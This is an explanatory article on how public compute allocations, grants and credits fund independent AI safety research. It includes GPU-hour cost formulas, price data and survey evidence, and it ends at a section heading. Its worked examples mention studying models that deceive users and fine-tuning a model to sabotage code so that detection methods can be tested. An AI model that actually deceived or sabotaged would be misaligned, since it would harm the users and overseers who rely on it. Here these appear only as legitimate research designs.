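# Public compute allocations as funding for independent AI safety researchers

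## What it means to fund research with computer time

A public compute allocation is a fixed amount of time on a publicly funded computer, awarded by a government body to a named project for a set period. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train, run or study AI models. The US and British governments now offer such time to AI researchers, including safety researchers who do not work for the companies that build the most capable systems. An allocation can replace a cash grant or supplement one. How much it helps depends on whether the researchers mainly lack compute or other things, such as money, colleagues or access to the models they want to study.

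### A team with 10,000 GPU-hours and no money

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British government's main funder of research, runs an entry route to the two supercomputers of the UK AI Research Resource (AIRR). According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, each successful project gets up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no money. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU, the usual AI chip) reserved for one hour, so the full allocation is enough to run between four and five chips day and night for the three months.

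Suppose a nonprofit with three researchers wins such an award. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) estimates training times for well-known open models on common chips. By its figures, 10,000 GPU-hours on H100s, data-centre chips of the same generation as those in Isambard-AI, would be roughly enough for the team to train a language model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) thirteen times, one with 2.8 billion three times, or one with 6.9 billion once.

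Some safety experiments need more than that. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models to test whether training on text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, twice the whole award. But they got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in roughly the last tenth of training. A team that started from an existing model and repeated only that stage could probably run four or five versions on its 10,000 hours.

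None of this covers wages, the largest missing item. Geodesic Research, the Cambridge nonprofit that carried out *Alignment Pretraining*, asked donors for about $330,000 to pay three researchers for six months, or about $165,000 for three months. *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a 2026 proposal to donors on the funding website Manifund, prices an H200 (a close relative of the H100) at $3.00 an hour. At that rate the award is worth about $30,000, and the team's wages for three months are more than five times as much.

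The same proposal includes smaller costs of $2,500 for a year's storage and $23,000 for API access, which means sending requests to a model that its developer hosts and paying for the text sent and received. Nearly all of the API money would pay for a commercial model to grade the answers of the models being tested. The project is very large, at 247,500 GPU-hours. Its first stage needs 23,500 GPU-hours and only about $900 of API calls, so a team with a tenth of the compute might spend very little on API access, depending on how it scores its results. The proposal doesn't include salaries, which is why compute appears to make up 96% of its cost.

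The costs of data and engineering are harder to estimate. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens (word fragments) of synthetic documents for their experiment, partly with commercial models. An unskilled team can also waste a lot of machine time. Khandelwal and colleagues found that training a 1-billion-parameter model on four A100 chips would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best settings they could find. UKRI starts the allocation as soon as it approves a project and will not defer it, so the team needs its people in post and its code working before then.

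### Allocations, vouchers, credits, grants and prizes

An allocation is in-kind funding, which is support given as a good or service instead of money. Compute vouchers and cloud credits are also in-kind funding. The three differ mainly in how much choice the researcher has. They differ from grants and prizes in what they can buy and when they arrive.

| Form of support | What the researcher receives | When it arrives | What it can buy |
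|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Money | Before the work, at once or in instalments | Whatever the funder permits, including pay and compute |
| Allocation | Time on a shared public computer | During the work, as the machine runs | Hours on that computer |
| Compute voucher | An entitlement to buy compute, with the public funder paying all or part of the bill | During the work, as suppliers send their bills | Compute from any approved supplier |
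| Cloud credits | A prepaid balance with one commercial provider | Before the work, for spending during it | That provider's services |
| Prize | Money | After a result | Anything |

When the funding is paid determines who bears the loss if the research fails. A grant is paid in advance, so the funder loses the money. A prize is paid only after the work succeeds, so the researcher bears the costs, and someone with no savings or employer may be unable to compete. With a compute allocation, the public loses the machine time, and the researcher or their employer loses the wages.

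A researcher has little reason to prefer $30,000 of computer time to $30,000 in cash, which could buy the time or other things, so the case for giving compute has to rest on something else, possibly cost or control. In 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of owning a machine with eight A100 chips at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon's cloud service for five years. The first figure leaves out the staff who keep a machine running, but a government that already owns a supercomputer may well be able to supply an hour for less than a researcher would pay. On control, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute is easy to measure and to withhold, more so than data or algorithms. A funder can therefore see how many hours a project used and stop the supply, although usage records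 don't show whether the research was any good.

How much work a GPU-hour covers also depends on the chip. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model would take 77 days on four RTX 3090s, which are desktop chips, and 8 days on four H100s. An applicant offered "10,000 GPU-hours" can tell little from that figure without knowing which chip it refers to.

### Who counts as an independent safety researcher

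An independent safety researcher is someone who studies AI safety and does not work for a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable models. Geodesic Research counts as independent even though staff at all three companies advise it, because the definition depends on who employs the researcher.

University researchers can use public schemes most easily because the university employs them, often runs a small cluster of its own, and can sign the terms of an award. Some calls exclude researchers without an institution. The British government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, for example, was open only to members of research groups in universities or public-sector research organisations.

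Staff at nonprofits can use UKRI's entry route, since its November 2025 guidance lists charities and not-for-profit organisations as eligible. They face stricter financial terms, though. A non-academic body doing a feasibility study or industrial research must declare its project costs and fund whatever the compute does not cover. For a small organisation, the compute may make up at most 70% of the total. A $30,000 award therefore requires a project costing at least about $42,900, with the nonprofit funding the other $12,900. The team in the example would meet that condition through its wages, if they are funded and count as eligible costs. The same team would be ineligible for a universities-only call or for UKRI's route for small and medium-sized businesses, which offers 20,000 GPU-hours per project.

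Unaffiliated researchers, who work alone or between jobs, have the most trouble. UKRI rejects Gmail addresses and requires the project lead's contract with an eligible organisation to outlast the project, so these researchers need a host. *Alignment Pretraining* lists one of its six authors as "Independent", alongside people at Geodesic, two universities and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches AI risks. Geodesic began under a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that handles money and contracts for a young project.

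### The binding constraint

Sastry and colleagues describe data, algorithms and compute as the inputs to AI development, with people needed for all three. Safety research uses the same inputs and often also requires access to someone else's model. A project's binding constraint is the input that would raise its output most if the project had a little more of it.

Imagine a project with two researchers and four GPUs. Every experiment takes one researcher a week, and it also occupies some number *g* of GPUs for that week. With *R* researchers and *G* GPUs, the project completes whichever is smaller, *R* or *G/g*, experiments a week. The value of extra help then depends heavily on *g*:

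| | Experiments a week if each needs four GPUs | Experiments a week if each needs one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers, four GPUs | 1 | 2 |
| Add a third researcher | 1 | 3 |
| Add four GPUs instead | 2 | 2 |

The team is the same in both columns, and only the kind of experiment differs. In the first column the team is short of compute, so a new colleague would have to wait for a free machine. In the second it is short of people, so new GPUs would sit idle. The constraint also changes as a funder adds compute. Once the project in the first column has eight GPUs, its researchers and its chips are both fully busy, and four more GPUs would add nothing until somebody else joined.

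Four GPUs for a week cost about $2,000 at $3.00 per GPU-hour, while Geodesic's budget implies roughly $4,200 for a week of a researcher's time. A funder who cares about results per dollar should divide each gain by its cost. In a less clear-cut case than this one, the cheaper input might be the better choice even if the more expensive one would add more.

Real projects are less rigid than the formula because people can substitute for chips. An engineer who cuts a training run from 41 days to 18 helps a project as much as a funder who more than doubles its hardware. Chips are a weaker substitute for people. A team with spare GPUs can run more variants of an experiment, but someone still has to choose which ones to run and read the results.

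Geodesic, for example, told donors that "Staffing, not compute, is our bottleneck." It had about $500,000 worth of H100 time from AISI for the first quarter of 2026, roughly three times what its three researchers would cost over the same period, and one of its founders was still a doctoral student. Geodesic was asking for salaries, so it had an obvious reason to say this, but its later conduct partly fits the claim. After the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving agreed to support it, Geodesic announced two new researchers and advertised for four more. It also planned to acquire a second cluster, although it already had access to Isambard, presumably because more staff and larger models had increased its need for compute.

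### How computer time came to be something that funders award

Funders awarded computer time long before modern AI. In 1982 a series of reports warned that American academics had almost no access to the fastest computers, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) responded by buying time on existing machines and passing it on. More than 200 projects at 80 institutions shared over 5,000 hours in that first phase, according to a task force reporting to NSF (1995). NSF then established four supercomputer centres in 1985 and a fifth in 1986, which formed boards of experts to review requests. Other methods have always existed alongside peer review. When NERSC, the US Department of Energy's supercomputing centre, introduced a new peer-review process, that process covered 40% of the centre's computing resources, and the department's own programmes allocated the other 60%.

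The American system treated computer time as a supplement to a salary and research budget from elsewhere, so a researcher with neither started at a disadvantage. According to XSEDE's *XRAC Reviewer Manual* (2019), the experts who judged large requests for time on NSF-funded machines did not reassess the science if a national agency or foundation had already reviewed it and was funding it. They assessed whether the methods suited the question, the plan made sense and the applicant would use the machine efficiently. An applicant without such a grant also had to persuade them of the scientific merit.

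AI gave grants of computer time a new purpose, which was to narrow the gap in access to computing power between large technology firms and non-elite universities. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) called this gap the "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They gathered 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and took 2012 as the turning point, when a GPU-trained neural network won a prominent image-recognition contest and made the method popular. They used conferences outside AI to estimate how many papers each group would otherwise have published. By that estimate, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than expected, universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more, and universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed concluded that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud", an idea that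 computer scientists were already promoting.

Ahmed and Wahed have stronger evidence that research became more concentrated than that compute was the reason. Their comparison with other conferences measures the overall effect of deep learning's rise, and they note that large firms were also hiring professors away from universities and held data that nobody else had. Their evidence for compute in particular is an analysis of the words in the papers, which showed firms publishing more on deep learning. Some of the gap they attribute to compute may have come from firms hiring away researchers.

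The gap in machines has not closed since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, while the research group Epoch AI could identify none from academia. Both governments have built something like the research cloud. The US National AI Research Resource has run as a pilot since January 2024, and Britain has AIRR. The older American programmes give some reason to doubt that such schemes reach researchers widely. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to Allen and Taufer.

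## Working out how much compute a safety project needs

Applicants for computer time have to state how many GPU-hours they need, and applicants for a cash grant have to state what those hours would cost. The same short calculation gives both numbers. Safety projects need anywhere from no GPU-hours, when researchers only send questions to a commercial model, to 100,000 or more, when they train models from scratch.

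### The procedure

1. List every run the project needs, including the control experiments.
2. Estimate the GPU-hours for one run of each kind from the size of the model, the number of tokens and the speed of the chip.
3. Multiply by the number of repeats. Add runs for the hyperparameter search, which means trying out settings such as the learning rate, and for runs that crash or turn out to contain a mistake.
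4. Add API spending, both on the models under study and on any model that grades their answers.
5. Convert the GPU-hours into money at a current rental price.

The second step needs some arithmetic. When a model with *N* parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. This gives two standard approximations for a run on *D* tokens:

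- Training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*
- Inference operations (running a trained model) ≈ 2 × *N* × *D*

For inference, *D* includes both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. For the many recent open-weight models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* is the number used, although the chips still need enough memory for all the parameters. Both formulas leave out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which is minor for short texts but can make up most of the compute for very long ones.

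The operations then convert into time:

- GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time moving data in and out of memory or waiting for one another. An H100's peak speed is about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most training uses. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for well-tuned training, it does about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Text generation usually has far lower utilisation because the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each new token. Processing many requests together helps, but 5% is a safer figure for planning.

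### What university hardware can train

Khandelwal and colleagues tested how far off such estimates can be. They timed a few training steps for nine well-known models on four kinds of GPU, then extrapolated to a full training run. With default settings, training the Pythia language models would take six times as long as estimated at 100% utilisation, which implies a utilisation of about 17%. The best settings they found made training 4.3 times faster on average, which brings utilisation to roughly 70%.

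These gains came from software that uses the chip more efficiently and from methods that save memory, such as splitting a model's data across several GPUs. The best combination was hard to guess, and it was 2.3 times faster than the median and 4.7 times faster than the worst. Searching for it took about two hours on average, so the search is worth doing before a training run that will take weeks.

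The table shows how many days their best settings would take on four GPUs, which a typical respondent to their survey could use for days at a time.

| Pythia model | Four RTX 3090s (desktop) | Four A100s (data centre) | Four H100s (data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

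A university group with four A100s would need almost six months to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Four H100s would need 69 days, and that figure can be used to check the formula. Each Pythia model trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the run takes 6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 1.2 × 10²² operations. At peak speed that would take 3,500 H100-hours. Sixty-nine days on four chips is 6,600 H100-hours, so utilisation is just over half. Khandelwal and colleagues used random data and warn that real runs may have extra overheads, which is a reason to plan for 40% utilisation.

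Memory can matter as much as speed. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 110 gigabytes for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues could not train that model on any single GPU, even with memory-saving methods. Training it on two H100s would take 220 days, or about 10,600 GPU-hours, compared with 6,600 GPU-hours on four, because the methods needed to fit the model on two GPUs slow training down. An applicant should therefore check how many GPUs a scheme lets a project use at once, as well as how many hours it offers.

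### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

The price of a GPU-hour depends on who is renting and for how long. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The index gives more weight to large rentals, so the advertised price is probably the better guide for a small team renting a few chips on demand.

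Some suppliers charge more. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that this was its second increase in three months and that customers who reserve large clusters for several months can get a discount.

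The table compares these list prices with market prices from the trading platform Ornn. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported the September prices in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The increases come from Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which reports the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's analysis of Ornn's data.

| Chip | Market price per hour, early September 2026 | Nebius on-demand price from 1 October 2026 | Rise in rental price, January to late October 2026 |
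|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | $4.50 | 35% |
| H200 | $4.56 | $5.40 | 160% |
| B200 | $6.75 | $8.50 | 120% |

A B200 costs about twice as much as an H100, but its peak speed is also a little over twice as high, so the price per operation is similar.

GPU rental prices have risen sharply over the past year. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The October 2026 index price of $2.74 is about 60% above the October 2025 contract price, but it covers a different kind of rental, so the like-for-like rise may be smaller. Such increases can leave a project short of money within months. Geodesic's 2026 proposal for 247,500 GPU-hours assumed $3.00 an hour for an H200, or $742,500 in total. At September's market price, the same hours would cost about $1.13 million. Unlike a fixed cash grant, an allocation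 in GPU-hours protects a project from this risk.

Prices also change within weeks. The H100 price that 정 reported had been $2.69 a month earlier, 18% lower. By early December, there were signs of a weaker market. Brokers told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI start-ups had rented more capacity than they could use. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that prices for multi-year contracts had dropped sharply while the main rental indexes held fairly steady. A team should therefore check the price on the day it applies. S&P Global Energy now gives subscribers daily US prices for four Nvidia chips, with separate figures for on-demand rental and for cheaper capacity that the supplier can interrupt.

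The examples below assume a price of $3.50 per H100-hour and API prices of $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received. The API prices are illustrative of a capable commercial model. The run sizes and allowances for failure are rough estimates, which applicants should replace with figures from a pilot.

### Evaluating models through an API

In a black-box evaluation, researchers study only a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a team wants to measure how often four commercial models deceive a user. It writes 300 prompts and collects five answers to each from every model, for 6,000 answers in total. At 1,000 tokens per prompt and 1,500 per answer, the team pays $18 for 6 million input tokens and $135 for 9 million output tokens. A grading model then processes 3,000 tokens for each answer, including the grading instructions, and writes 200, which costs another $72.

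The total is $225, or $450 if the team budgets for a full rerun in case it finds a flaw in its prompts. The project needs no GPU-hours. The biggest uncertainty is the length of the answers. Models that reason at length before answering can produce many thousands of tokens, and providers charge for those tokens. At 15,000 tokens an answer, the project would cost nearly $2,900.

An agentic evaluation costs much more. The model uses tools to work through a long task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program, while the researchers check whether it breaks a rule. Programs that run such agents typically send the entire history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a task with 300 steps sends 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 45 million, tokens. At full price, one attempt costs $135.

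Many providers give a large discount on cached tokens, which are text they have recently processed and stored. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the model writes half of the new text at each step, an attempt costs about $17. With 50 tasks, four models and five attempts at each, the total is about $17,000. Pilots and broken runs could easily add half as much again, bringing it to about $25,000. The number of steps matters most, because tripling the length of a task raises its cost more than sixfold. An attempt with 100 steps would cost only about $2.50.

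Published costs are of a similar order. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, cost thousands of dollars for some models, or at least several dollars a problem. Cached tokens made up a significant part of the bill.

### Why evaluations of the newest models have become dearer

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked these costs over time. They matched the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks, in science, competition mathematics and programming, with archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer record-holders were larger and reasoned for longer.

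An evaluator's budget therefore depends on the research question. A team that can study a behaviour in any reasonably capable model can expect the same experiment to get cheaper, but a team that tests each new frontier model for danger has to pay for the top-scoring model every time. If the cost of the agentic evaluation above followed the trend for top-scoring models, it would rise from $25,000 to between $75,000 and $450,000 after a year.

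The high figure is especially uncertain because only seven models set a record on the science benchmark during the study, and only five on each of the others, so one expensive model could change the trend considerably. The estimate of falling prices is also weak for programming, where the data are consistent with no fall. Average costs rose much less than the cost of the record-holders, and stayed roughly flat on SWE-bench Verified.

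Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower token prices will reduce the cost of an evaluation only if the newest models don't cancel the saving by writing more tokens. GPU rents rose over the same year, so teams that can run an open-weight model either on rented chips or through a paid API have more reason to consider the API.

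### Experiments on open-weight models

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, so they usually need a model they can run themselves. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as flattery or a bug in a program.

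A team might train sparse autoencoders on an 8-billion-parameter model, using a billion tokens of text. Running the model on this text takes 2 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or 1.6 × 10¹⁹, operations. If the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers at a given layer, an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about 540 million parameters and takes 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. The team trains 24 of them, for eight layers at three levels of sparsity. The total is 9.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take about 130 H100-hours at 20% utilisation, a cautious assumption for custom code.

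Finding good settings and repeating failed runs might triple this to 390 hours. The researchers then have to experiment with what they have trained, switching features on and off to see how the model's behaviour changes. The formula leaves out this work, which adds 400 hours if a GPU is reserved for 50 hours a week over eight weeks, including time it sits idle while someone thinks. In total, the project needs about 800 GPU-hours, worth $2,800, and perhaps $100 of API calls to label the features.

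Storage needs can be unexpectedly large. Saving a single layer's activations for a billion tokens would take about eight terabytes, so teams often train their autoencoders while the model runs and discard the activations as they go.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, takes even less arithmetic. Researchers use it to create a model with a known fault, such as a tendency to sabotage code, to study how the fault arises or test ways to detect it. Three passes through 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each come to 9 million tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this requires 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 2.4 H100-hours at 20% utilisation.

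But adjusting all the parameters of such a model takes about 512 gigabytes of memory, so the team has to reserve eight H100s. Half an hour of loading and saving uses another four GPU-hours, more than the training itself. Generating 5,000 test answers adds about one. Each run therefore takes roughly eight GPU-hours. Training the faulty model and three controls five times each takes 20 runs. Finding good settings might take 20 more, and another eight could fail. The total is just under 400 GPU-hours, or $1,400. Grading the answers from the 40 successful runs would cost about $630, nearly a third of the project's $2,000 budget. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less memory and would reduce the GPU bill further.

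### Pre-training, the expensive extreme

Researchers who want to change what a model learns first have to train it from scratch. Each run took Tice and colleagues 20,000 H100-hours, so a study comparing four versions of that size would need 80,000. Adding a quarter for pilots and crashes brings the total to 100,000 hours, or $350,000. That margin is a much smaller share of the total than in the fine-tuning example because a sensible team would search for good settings on smaller models. Repeating each version five times would be too expensive, so such studies usually have weaker evidence on how much of a result is due to chance.

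Generating synthetic training documents could add a lot to this. At $15 per million tokens, the 11 billion tokens that Tice and colleagues generated would cost $165,000. A team with an allocation could instead generate them with a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model, which would take about 4,000 GPU-hours at 5% utilisation.

If the team changes only the last tenth of training, four versions with the same margin come to 10,000 GPU-hours.

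### How the projects compare with typical awards

At $3.50 an hour, a $650 grant buys about 186 H100-hours. An allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours is worth $35,000, and one of 1.4 million is worth $4.9 million. The agentic evaluation costs less than $35,000, but the 10,000-hour allocation would cover none of it unless the team switched to open-weight models.

For the two projects on open-weight models, the compute costs so little that applying for an allocation may not be worthwhile. Geodesic's budget implied about $4,200 for a week of a researcher's time, so the $2,800 of compute in the interpretability project costs just over three days' pay. A team with some cash would save money by renting the chips if the application would take longer than that. An allocation is much more valuable for pre-training, where the compute costs more than most small teams could hope to raise.

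| Project | GPU-hours | API spending | Total cost | Grant of $650 | Allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours | Allocation of 1.4 million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box evaluation | 0 | $450 | $450 | Covers it | No help | No help |
| Fine-tuning a faulty model | 400 | $630 | $2,000 | A third of the cost | 25 times the hours needed, but no API money | 3,500 times the hours needed, but no API money |
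| Interpretability with sparse autoencoders | 800 | $100 | $2,900 | A fifth of the cost | 12 times the hours needed | 1,750 times the hours needed |
| Long agentic evaluation | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | Under 3% of the cost | No help | No help |
| Pre-training study, last tenth only | 10,000 | Small | $35,000 | 2% of the cost | Just enough | 140 times the hours needed |
| Full pre-training study | 100,000 | Small if the team generates its own data | $350,000 | 0.2% of the cost | A tenth of the hours needed | 14 times the hours needed |

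## Finding out what limits outside safety research

Governments that give researchers computer time assume that compute is what those researchers lack. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) notes that proposals to spend $2.25 billion on NAIRR, the US scheme, relied on this assumption, although nobody had surveyed AI researchers about it directly. Compute clearly limits most full pre-training studies, but not evaluations run through an API. A funder therefore has to find out how often compute is the binding constraint, and for whom.

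### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest method is to ask researchers what they need. They know their own projects better than any funder does, but they have a reason to ask for whatever is being offered, and they notice some shortages more than others. A doctoral student who waits two days for a GPU knows that chips are scarce, but may not know whether the lab is short of money for salaries.

Abandoned projects are better evidence, because a researcher who dropped a study for lack of GPUs actually gave up work. But counting them misses the studies that nobody started. One respondent told Gelles and colleagues, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who does this may never abandon a project for lack of compute, even if compute has influenced every choice of topic.

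Publication records cover thousands of projects and don't depend on anyone's opinion. They can show whether papers that used more chips did better, but they can't easily show why, because groups with more chips usually also have more staff and better-known professors.

Unused hours are the clearest sign that something other than compute limited a project. A team that wins 10,000 GPU-hours and uses 2,000 was probably short of people or working code, although long queues or unfamiliar software could have the same effect. Full use is weaker evidence that compute was the limit, because the hours are free and expire, so a team may run experiments of little value to use them up. The operator of a public computer has a record of every job, so a scheme that has run for a year can check how much of its allocation each project used.

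### What American AI researchers said in 2022

Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected email addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added 3,894 people with AI jobs in industry, found through LinkedIn data. They received 410 complete and 123 partial survey responses, mostly in June 2022. Of those who finished, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

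The survey asked respondents about their most significant project of the past five years. For that project, 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These figures, often the first quoted against compute schemes, have limited bearing on what a funder should buy, because an input can be essential without being scarce. A team with plenty of skilled people could rate talent as extremely important and still gain more from another GPU than from another colleague.

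Gelles and colleagues also asked what respondents would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled, which comes closer to measuring a binding constraint. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Because respondents were choosing how to spend money, they presumably took prices into account, as a funder would.

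The answers about changed plans are more mixed. Respondents had rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. They had revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. Lack of compute had led 76% to revise a project at least sometimes in the past two years, but 43% had never rejected one for that reason. A likely explanation is that researchers can often shrink an experiment to fit their machines, for example by training a smaller model, though the smaller model may not show the behaviour they wanted to study.

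University researchers reported spending less on compute than industry researchers but using a similar number of GPU-hours. The two groups may still have used different amounts of computing power, because Gelles and colleagues did not adjust for the type of chip, and an hour on a desktop chip does far less work than one on a data-centre chip. University researchers were also more likely to say that their needs had grown faster than their access, though they were not significantly more worried about the next decade.

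Heavy users were the main exception to the general pattern. The more GPU-hours respondents had used on their most compute-intensive project, the more they worried about having enough compute in future, and the more often they had changed plans because they didn't have enough. Academics in the highest usage bracket, which began at about 50,000 GPU-hours, worried most. Pre-training studies in AI safety fall into the same range. CSET adds, in the executive summary of a longer report on the survey, that heavy users more often put compute first in their budgets. It warns that large public compute schemes could widen existing inequalities, presumably because heavy users would be most eager to apply, and recommends combining these schemes with policies that develop talent.

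Respondents could also choose which kinds of government help they would find useful. Grants came first, with 325 votes, followed by compute with 268, data with 238 and technical staff with 148. So compute would have been useful even to many researchers who weren't mainly short of it. In written comments, eight people doubted that a compute-heavy approach would achieve much, and five doubted that a government computer would stay accessible, well supported and up to date. A few asked for technical staff to help them move their work onto an unfamiliar machine.

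The survey has four weaknesses for a funder of safety research in 2026. It took place months before the release of ChatGPT, after which many more researchers began working on large language models. It sampled people who had published at leading venues or already had AI jobs, so it missed anyone whom a lack of compute had kept out. It did not sample safety researchers as a group. The response rate was also very low, at under 2% if Gelles and colleagues wrote to everyone on their lists. The questionnaire is public, in the online repository *Compute Survey 2022*, so a safety funder could ask its own applicants the same questions.

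### Smaller surveys and larger counts since then

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academics in April 2024, after language models had become the focus of much of the field, and found more frustration. Of the respondents, 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at 3 out of 5 or lower, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Some reported waiting two to three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. For 41%, the institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of the models they can train.

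The survey had only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited them by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, which may have attracted people with a complaint. About 60% were doctoral students, who rarely have to find money for salaries. The survey also didn't ask respondents to compare compute with anything else, so it shows that many academics want more GPUs, but not that GPUs are what they need most.

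Its figures on hardware are more useful. Better-equipped respondents could use the typical four GPUs for weeks rather than days, which is enough for a good deal of safety work. Training and tuning the sparse autoencoders in the interpretability project described earlier takes about 390 H100-hours, or about 13 days on four A100s, which have roughly a third of an H100's peak speed. The full pre-training study would take about nine years on the same chips.

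Published papers point to a similar scale. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) analysed 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. All were about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Among papers that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. Only papers on pre-training used significantly more than the rest. Papers on security, which includes privacy and resistance to adversarial attacks, had a lower median, but the difference could have been due to chance.

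Four GPUs are therefore enough for a typical paper at a top conference. That could mean most researchers don't need more, or that they have learned to choose questions they can answer with four GPUs. The figure is probably too low. Fewer than 17% of the papers stated how many GPUs they used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. Where they could compare the two sources, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than the paper did and 15% reported fewer. Some explained that they had run experiments that weren't in the paper.

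Hao and colleagues conclude that access to more GPUs makes publication at a top venue more likely, but their evidence is thin. Only one of the eight conferences, ICLR, publishes the papers it rejects. Its rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than its accepted ones, but they also had fewer authors, and the two groups' GPU use overlapped almost completely.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied the link between computing power and citations in more detail in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*. They examined 13,921 papers from three conferences on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. For the 5,360 papers that named both the type and number of GPUs, they calculated computing power by multiplying the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed. The median rose almost fourteenfold between 2020 and 2025, another reason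 to treat the 2022 survey as dated.

Compute was much more concentrated than citations or awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing power, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most-cited 10% for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others.

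Chen, Bao and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year and conference, adjusting for the number of authors and institutions. Papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked, on average, 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. With a different way of ranking papers across fields, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Even if the larger estimate reflected cause and effect, few funders would pay to go from four to 40 H100s for a gain of three and a half percentile points. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted 123 days, so the increase would take about 106,000 extra GPU-hours, or $370,000 at $3.50 an hour.

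### Why citations cannot settle the question

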